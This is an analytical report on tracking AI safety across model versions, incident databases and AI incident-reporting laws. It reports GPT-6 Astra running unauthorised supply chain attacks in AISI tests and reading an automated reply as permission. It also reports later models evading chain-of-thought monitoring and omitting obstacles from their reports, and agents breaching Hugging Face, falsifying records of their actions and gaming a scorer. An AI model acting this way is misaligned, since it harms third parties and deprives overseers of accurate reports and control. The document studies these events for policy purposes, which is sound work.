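Although these averages improved, the newest models from OpenAI and Google made certain memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. Most models, old and new, still failed to clean outside text before writing it to a log. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to repeat their security checks after every change of model, even when the overall score has improved. Their comparison doesn't isolate what caused the progress, partly because the earliest OpenAI and Google models answered directly, while the later ones reasoned first.

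The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the largest improvement. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model generation's safety rules and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The 40-fold figure covers safeguards as a whole, so some of the gain may come from filters around the model.

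### Two rankings of GPT-6 Astra

On September 28, 2026, AISI published a study of how often OpenAI's models carried out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters meant to block dangerous hacking) switched off. AISI recorded how often each model completed a supply chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that this happened in 0% of runs for GPT-5.5, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for a pre-release GPT-6 Astra.

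The percentages would fit 48 runs per model, which would mean Astra completed 14 attacks and Sol three. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

OpenAI ranks the same two models in the opposite order, calling Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given Codex, the company's coding agent.

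Both results could be right. OpenAI's simulation covered its own staff's coding work, while AISI ran a security test with a safeguard removed. A model could behave better in most of its work and worse when a task involves hacking. Completing an attack also takes skill, and GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it could not finish its attacks. The rise to 29.2% may therefore reflect greater ability as well as any change in the models' willingness to attack.

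Astra also behaved better than its predecessors in one respect. It often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In real use a person might have refused, so Astra's attack rate depends partly on how AISI worded the reply. AISI's main reservation is that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation and behaved differently.

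Customers would conclude from OpenAI's comparison alone that the new model was safer, and from AISI's that it was less safe. A general safety score would be misleading here. It is more useful to know which behaviour the testers measured, on what kind of task and with which safeguards.

### How a changed test can look like a changed model

Mitra's revisions to the Gemma paper show how much the attack success rate depends on the scoring rule. The first version counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack, including harmless ones, which gave Gemma 3 a rate of 68.7%. The second version, from November 2026, also required the answer to be harmful, which lowered the same model's rate to 33.7%.

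The rate falls 21 points from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 when the new, stricter rule is applied to both models. Comparing Gemma 3's figure from the old version (68.7%) with Gemma 4's from the new one (12.3%) would give a drop of 56 points, 35 of which come from the change in rule.

A grader can change even when the rule stays the same. In Franco's study, OpenAI's judge model confirmed 66.5% of the apparent successes, while Google's confirmed only 20.0%. A developer that replaced the first judge with the second between releases could report a large improvement without changing its own model. Judge models also get new versions, so this could happen without anyone intending it.

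Safeguards cause the same kind of confusion. If a developer tests the old model without a filter and the new one with it, the filter's effect will look like progress in the model. People can also make the opposite mistake and judge a product by tests of the model without its safeguards. AISI tested Astra with the classifiers off, so its figure is weak evidence of how often the public product would succeed in such an attack.

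The remedy is to change one thing at a time. When the test has to change, the developer can rerun the older model on the new version, as Anthropic did in its series on reward hacking. This works only if the old model is still available. Models may also recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra. If a newer model is better at recognising tests, its score could stay the same even though it behaves worse in real use.

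### Snapshots, aliases and undisclosed updates

A careful comparison of model versions helps only if people know which version they are using. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, with an identifier that always refers to it. An alias is a name that the developer can reassign to a different version.

Software built by customers of the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, connects to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and requests the model by name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" had been available continuously since May 2024, while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in 19 months. Two customers who reported failures of deepseek-chat a year apart could be describing quite different models. Someone who tried to reproduce the older failure today might not see it, and might wrongly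 conclude that DeepSeek had fixed it.

DeepSeek listed these changes in its public release notes, so an investigator who knows when a failure happened can at least look up the version. A silent update, which Abraham and Bucknall describe as a change that materially affects what users experience without public disclosure, is harder to trace. The change may be to the model's weights, a system prompt, a filter or the software that chooses which model answers. So even a snapshot identifier may not show exactly which system a user had, because two people could use the same snapshot a week apart with different filters.

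A model's answers can also depend on which company runs it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Some hosting companies store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save computing power, which can change its answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.

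Customers who use an alias receive improvements without doing anything. A customer who stays on a snapshot gets predictable behaviour, but also keeps any fault in it until they switch to a newer version. Developers eventually retire snapshots too. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service planned to keep it until September. After a model's last host withdraws it, outsiders can no longer use it as the baseline for a new test.

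### The "Silent Updates" scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked 29 questions on topics such as version names, release notes, retirement policies and safety results, and used only public documents and ordinary API access. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

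The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Publishes safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Explains how to keep using one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Has terms of use that clearly allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
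| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish results, but outsiders can have trouble matching a result to a specific model version. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for instance, reports scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". Customers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores. Anyone checking GPT-5's sycophancy results would have to guess whether they had the right version.

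Anthropic came closest to linking its test results to the model it released. It stated that it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, though for some dangerous capabilities it reported the highest score from several internal versions. Customers still have no public method for checking that the model answering them is the one Anthropic tested.

Chatbots are even harder to match to a specific model version. Seven of the nine companies also run one, and none disclosed which snapshot it used at a given time. People who report a harmful conversation usually can't identify the snapshot either, so only the company can link their reports to a version.

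The scorecard measures only what outsiders can see, so a low score is not evidence that a company secretly changes its models or that its models are unsafe. One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The paper gives both three and four as the number of companies that document changes in the behaviour of an existing version. The finding on benchmarking depends partly on interpretation. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, while five other companies ban using their services to build competing products, which may or may not cover a safety test.

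Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so any change produces a new code. An evaluator can record the code and later request exactly the same version.

Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a company should disclose a change. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. A change to a surrounding component, such as a system prompt or filter, would require a logged notice within a fixed time. They do not set the thresholds, and they warn that companies might tune their models to the test prompts specified in the rules.

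### Records for investigators

An investigator needs more than the version name to establish why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what information would help. In one example, an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. Weak screening of inputs would be a cause within the system, and the malicious page would be a cause outside it. The agent may also have misunderstood what it read or made a bad decision, which the paper calls a cognitive error.

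Testing these explanations takes three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs** record what the agent received and did, and can include the user's prompts, the agent's chain of thought and its browser history.
- **System documentation and access** help an investigator examine the training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
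- **Information about the tools** helps to show what the agent could reach, whether a tool was faulty or insecure, and whether the agent could see the tool's errors.

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include some of this information. Because much of the rest is private, developers and companies that build products on their models would keep it and give it to investigators on request.

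The documentation has to describe the system as it was on the day of the incident. If the developer has since rewritten the system prompt, an investigator who reads the current one could look for the wrong cause. xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts to a code update that was live for only 16 hours. A dated log of every change to the model, prompt, scaffolding, filters and tool permissions would let an investigator rebuild the version that was running at the time. The component notices that Abraham and Bucknall propose would make part of such a log public.

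Investigators also need access to the model, because logs show what happened once but not how often it would happen again. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach could read transcripts but could not run the main model involved, so they could not repeat the events with one condition changed.

### What public changelogs cover

The nearest public equivalent of a change record is a changelog, in which a company lists its updates. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's website based on research by The Future Society, describes an analysis of 143 changelogs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that arises because so many people and products depend on these models.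 Only 4.8% of the updates focused on improving safety or security.

The researchers sorted the updates by type and counted new features, greater capabilities and wider availability as possible sources of risk. A web search tool would count even if it never caused any harm, so these figures don't show that 61.1% of updates made models less safe. The base for the percentages is also unclear, because neither figure corresponds to a whole number out of 143.

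The low share of safety updates may partly reflect what companies choose to announce. Abraham and Bucknall found that companies document launches and prices much more reliably than changes in behaviour. A developer could fix a safety fault without mentioning it, or introduce one in an update it describes as an improvement. OpenAI later acknowledged that its release notes for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had given too little information. Changelogs are useful for tracking what companies say they changed, but they can't replace repeated tests.

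The article recommends a full risk assessment for new capabilities, features and platforms, and a simpler one or none for minor improvements. This would save effort, but someone would have to classify each update before knowing its effects. OpenAI expected users to find the GPT-4o update subtle, so it might have been classified as minor.

### What developers know, publish and let others check

Despite these gaps, at least some AI developers know how safety changes from one model to the next. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, although the company's head of safety systems told AFP that the model was better than earlier ones in some respects (*OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI could not have made that decision without comparing versions.

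OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra. According to excerpts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. They also resisted jailbreaks less well and refused a different set of high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

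OpenAI therefore released the models knowing about several regressions, which it published. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 then did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a closely related measure. OpenAI may have judged the decline small, or GPT-6.2 may have improved a great deal on GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell without GPT-6.1's results.

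The claim is more accurate for failures that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, and its metrics looked good. AISI believes information from past incidents is valuable for assessing new models, but it also calls finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question", Help Net Security reports. A developer may know exactly how its new model compares on 50 old problems without knowing anything about the one that will cause the next incident. Even for a known problem, a single test may give a misleading result, as the two rankings of Astra suggest.

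Developers publish only part of what they know. Three of the nine companies on the scorecard (Mistral, DeepSeek and Cohere) published no safety comparisons between versions, though they may have run them privately. The other six choose which tests to include and can drop one from the next model's card, as OpenAI did with its sycophancy score.

Outsiders can rerun a test on the exact version they want if the model is downloadable, as Gemma is. If a model runs only on the company's servers, they can test what is currently offered under its name, but they can't confirm that it is the version described in the system card. Developers could help with little effort by listing the exact snapshot identifier beside every published score and keeping that snapshot available for outside testing. Customers would still have to trust the company to run the version it names, unless an independent auditor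 could inspect the servers.

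## Incident databases, reporting laws and the assessment of future risk

Running the same test on two models shows whether a known failure has returned. Records of past incidents could also help developers and governments estimate which failures are likely in future and how much harm they would do. Critics say that people rarely use incident data this way, which is mostly true of public databases and of the promises in AI companies' safety policies. However, developers do build some tests from their own past failures.

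### What the public databases record

The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents when Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed it in *From Incidents to Insights*. Each entry collects public reports about one event, mostly news articles, and lists the alleged developer, deployer and victims. Some incidents have a single report and one has 58. By October 2025 the database had grown to 1,200 incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

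The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also finds events through the news, so both sources miss failures that journalists never hear about or don't think worth reporting. News articles rarely contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. The databases don't show how many people used the same system without trouble.

The entries can be hard to compare. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to every incident. They also list as unsettled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. For example, Waymo's illegal passings of school buses in Austin could count as one incident or more than 20.

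The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as their model. A post on its website repeats their original argument that companies "repeatedly make the same mistakes" because AI has no collective memory of its failures. But the database's editors work mostly from press coverage, while aviation databases contain the findings of specialist investigators, who can examine the wreckage and question the crew.

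Since 2023 the editors have tried to fill this gap by recording official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. Richards and colleagues found responses for 48 of the 962 incidents, and a response may only acknowledge what happened.

### What researchers have done with the data

Richards and colleagues found only "a handful of cases" in which researchers had used incident data to learn about more than the immediate technical failure. One study worked out what information would make different harms comparable. Two others categorized incidents, for example to show which AI tasks are prone to which kinds of failure. A fourth used the database in a university course and found that it made students feel more urgency about AI harms. Such studies can help people decide which risks to examine first, but they don't estimate how likely those risks are.

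The most detailed study they describe concerned the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous vehicle. Its author identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, that could inform later projects. He could do this because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. Few incidents in the database have a comparable published investigation.

Richards and colleagues counted published research up to early 2025, so their finding is weak evidence about what companies or insurers do privately. Sidhu and colleagues cite several large analyses of the databases, including one in which Rao and colleagues (2025) found gaps between the risks developers assume and the harms that occur. That analysis comes closer to assessing future risk because it can help developers find harms missing from their own documents.

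Researchers rarely forecast AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that people already forecast incidents in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping, while most work on AI incidents still consists of describing patterns or looking for causes.

### Why counting incidents does not measure risk

The expected number of incidents in a database equals the rate of harm per use multiplied by the number of uses and the share of harms that get reported. The example below uses invented numbers for a chatbot over two years, with the developer replacing the model between the first year and the second.

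| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per million conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Conversations in the year | 50 million | 200 million |
| Harms in the year | 100 | 200 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 20% |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 40 |

The new model is half as likely to cause harm in any one conversation, but total harm has doubled and the database shows four times as many incidents. The incident count doesn't give the total harm, which a regulator may care most about, or the rate per conversation, which a developer needs in order to tell whether its fix worked.

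Reporting delays also distort the data, because recent months can look safer than they were. For the driverless car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the average delay before a report appeared was 170 days.

People still want simple statements about whether a risk is growing. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline that referred to the blog post as a study and said it had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

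### A test against California's driving records

Public health agencies have a similar problem, since they rarely know about every case of a disease. During an epidemic they often describe its phase, such as acceleration or decline, and choose measures to match. Abraham and colleagues tried the same approach with AI incidents and defined six phases:

- no incidents observed
- rare incidents
- rapid growth without effective controls
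- persistently frequent incidents without effective controls
- continuing incidents that controls have made less frequent and less severe
- rare incidents with working controls

The researchers tested the method on driverless cars because California's records provide an unusually good check. Companies that test such cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. The researchers used the same rules to assign each month a phase, first from the AI Incident Database and then from the state's collision reports.

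The two sources assigned the same phase in 13 of 85 months (15.3%). The agreement expected by chance was 9.7%, which is the sum of the expected overlaps for all six phases. For example, if one source assigned a phase to half the months and the other assigned it to a fifth, they would agree on that phase in about a tenth of months even if they were unrelated.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

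kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A regulator using software that read only the database would therefore have learned almost nothing about which phase the state's records showed. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction, to allow for late reporting, did not produce a statistically significant correlation either.

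The result slightly overstates the disagreement between the sources. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the software labelled those months "no incidents observed". California had at least one collision every month and never received that label, so those 46 months could not match. The sources matched in a third of the other 39 months, which is still poor.

The two sources also covered different events. The state's records cover only autonomous testing in California, while the database's series included some incidents outside California and Tesla crashes in which a human was supposed to be supervising the car. A fairer test would first have removed the events that the state doesn't count. The stated dates or the month count must also be wrong, since January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, not 85.

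Mileage records provide a measure of use, which an incident database lacks. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly level, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use explains the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), meaning a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate had not changed.

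### Whether experts can do better

Abraham and colleagues conclude that software alone can't determine the phase, and that experts should judge it using incident data and their knowledge of the industry. To illustrate this, they read the database's reports and picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023, which matched some of the important changes in the state's records. The test was not blind, and people who already know an industry's history will find it easier to see that history in the data.

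The method also assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that incidents depend mainly on miles driven. An expert who relied on that assumption could mistake a regression, such as the one Waymo blamed on its August 2025 software, for the effect of more driving. The assumption suits language models even less, because their safety sometimes declines from one version to the next.

For most AI products, outsiders have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. In a second case study, Abraham and colleagues used the number of GitHub stars on eight deepfake tools instead, gradually discounting older stars. After this adjustment, the risk appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged. The shift persisted when they varied their assumptions, but a star shows only that someone liked or bookmarked a tool. The researchers accept that the result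 measures reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the true risk per use.

### What AI companies promise to do

Developers could make much better estimates because they know how many people use each model and can search its logs. Their safety frameworks, the policies in which they explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, rarely commit them to doing so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Three of these are especially relevant to incidents:

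| Company | Looks for new risks after release | Feeds new risks into its risk models | Has escalation procedures for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon | 10% | 0% | 25% |
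| Magic | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Cohere | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on adding new risks to their risk models. A score of 10% means that a company's framework barely mentions the subject, and 75% means that it covers the subject in substantial detail. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, but did little better than the others on this measure.

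Meta did best because it promises to design new assessments when its threat modelling reveals new ways for a model to cause a catastrophe. But Stelling and colleagues point out that this process starts only if a model could carry out a whole threat scenario. A model that helped with one dangerous step might not trigger it. Meta's framework also contains very little about escalating incidents, while NVIDIA's does well on escalation but has nothing about updating risk models.

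These scores are for written commitments, so a company with good private practices could still do badly. The criterion is also about novel risks, so a company might thoroughly investigate every repeat of a known failure and get no credit for it. G42's scores deserve some caution because the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework.

The assessment is also out of date for at least one company. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework but not version 3, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They describe version 3 as a move away from promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it was still improving its procedures for AI safety incidents. Neither change shows that a company now uses incidents to update its risk models.

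Some companies do more than their frameworks promise and use incident data in decisions about future models. Anthropic built tests from programming problems on which earlier Claude models had cheated, and OpenAI added alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after the Hugging Face breach. But such tests mainly show whether a model repeats a known kind of failure. To assess the risk, a developer would also have to estimate how often the conditions for that failure arise in use and how bad the results could be.

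### What the laws require developers to report

Governments could collect better data than the news provides by making developers report incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires such reports for systems that the law classes as high-risk. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties and can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's definition of a reportable incident.

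| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Not covered |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Do not trigger a report |
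| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | The same as in California |

The New York deadline comes from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and most of the other details on Article 73 and the state laws come from Sidhu and colleagues.

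The EU's serious incidents are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's critical safety incidents are narrower:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
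- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last of these can apply even if nobody is harmed, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. Under these definitions, the GPT-4o update that flattered its users would not have required a report in California, and would have required one in Europe only if someone had shown serious harm.

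According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's Code of Practice requires a root cause analysis, updates every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Developers first report the likely cause on the European Commission's template, then give the definitive cause in the final report. The American laws mainly require developers to notify the state and don't require a comparable analysis of causes.

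SB 53 separately requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send those assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services. Developers could in principle use their records of near misses to estimate future risk in these assessments, although the law does not require them to report each near miss.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, meaning finished products, but the Code applies to the models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that courts should read the definition broadly, because a literal reading would defeat the purpose of reporting. That interpretation seems sensible, but a company could dispute it.

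### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Part of the reason is that the state's definition covers loss of control only when it causes injury, and the breach injured nobody.

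The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because some agents had experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. The exception for tests of deception might not have applied, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. But the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer, and it would be hard to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York's law uses the same definition, so it would probably have led to the same result if it had been in force.

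The reporting threshold for a road crash is far lower than the one for an AI system that attacks another company. Waymo had to file a federal report within days when one of its cars caused minor injuries to a child.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. Article 73 probably did not apply, since the agents ran on research models in a test and were not part of a high-risk product. The Code of Practice fits better, but the breach still had to count as a serious incident, and most of the EU's categories of serious incident concern physical harm or infrastructure. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes that the EU rules did not require an independent investigation or oblige OpenAI to share its lessons with other developers.

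In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap by amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's definition of these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition fits the Hugging Face breach but not the events before it, when agents left one another messages on OpenAI's own server. Because it follows that breach so closely, the rule could easily miss early signs of future incidents.

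On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Bonta wants a court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices. Bonta also said the company had not given detailed information about dozens of other incidents.

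CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Bonta calling the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". That is far more than the six OpenAI had described in September, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Bonta counts as an incident or how many agents OpenAI ran. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had found.

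### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI published its brief on September 18, 2026, two months before the lawsuit. It recommends that governments:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
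5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

In the Hugging Face case, the first two of these together could have made the events of May and June reportable before the attack. With better tracing, Hugging Face could have learned sooner whose agents were attacking it. A preservation rule would have required OpenAI to copy the agents' messages before it rebuilt the server in early July.

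Independent investigators would add the most on training, which OpenAI's terms barred the outside researchers from examining. GovAI says voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. An investigator with legal powers could require answers if the law also gave it enough technical staff.

The seventh proposal would do the most to stop later models from repeating earlier failures. A regulator could ask for a repair plan that includes a regression test, and then ask for the next model's result on that test. The follow-up matters because a filed remedy may not work. Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the company filed its recall remedy with the regulator.

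### The burden of reporting near misses

Sidhu and colleagues note that wider reporting would create more work for companies and for the authorities that receive the reports, particularly if officials have to read each one. How serious this problem is depends on what has to be reported. A regulator could probably cope with 80 detailed reports from one company. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests alone, and if every blocked attempt to reach a forbidden file counted as a near miss, nobody could read all the reports.

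Supporters of wider reporting reply that events that look trivial on their own can add up to a serious problem. The notes that OpenAI's agents left on a server in May fit this argument well. A reasonable compromise would be to require full reports of the more serious near misses and only totals for the rest. Sidhu and colleagues also suggest that details that are hard to establish early, such as the number of people harmed, could be optional in the first report or come later.

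Totals of near misses, like totals of incidents, can rise because a company has improved its monitoring, even if its models behave no worse. If regulators punished high numbers, companies would have a reason to stop looking for near misses. Reports should therefore include how many agents ran and what share of them the company monitored, which would also supply the denominator that public databases lack.

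### Liability and safe harbours

Companies may hesitate to report failures that someone could use against them in court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and OpenAI had described many such signs in its own report three months earlier. Whether or not the state relied on that report, lawyers at other companies are likely to notice the sequence and advise publishing less.

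IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour that would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The brief also suggests that companies joining a voluntary scheme could pay a sum in advance and get it back in stages as long as they participated in good faith.

A safe harbour for incident reports could let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting its own negligence. A narrow safe harbour would avoid most of this risk. It could stop courts from using the report as evidence while leaving victims free to sue over the harm and prove it in other ways. But companies might not report candidly if the protection is too narrow, which is a good reason to begin with a pilot, as GovAI recommends.

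### Confidentiality

An incident report can reveal trade secrets or explain how to repeat an attack. SB 53 therefore exempts reports from California's public records law. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, also requires officials to strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before passing reports to other parts of government.

These protections address much of the objection to reporting, but they keep the information from other developers, who need it to avoid the same mistake. Outside researchers also can't use confidential reports to work out how often incidents happen.

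Frontier Model Forum members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The industry body's brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members put the agreement into practice. The agreement is also limited to national security and public safety risks, so it would probably not cover a failure such as sycophancy.

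Regulators could share a lesson from an incident report without releasing the report. For example, a short warning about the first message board could have left out OpenAI's name and how the agents got in.
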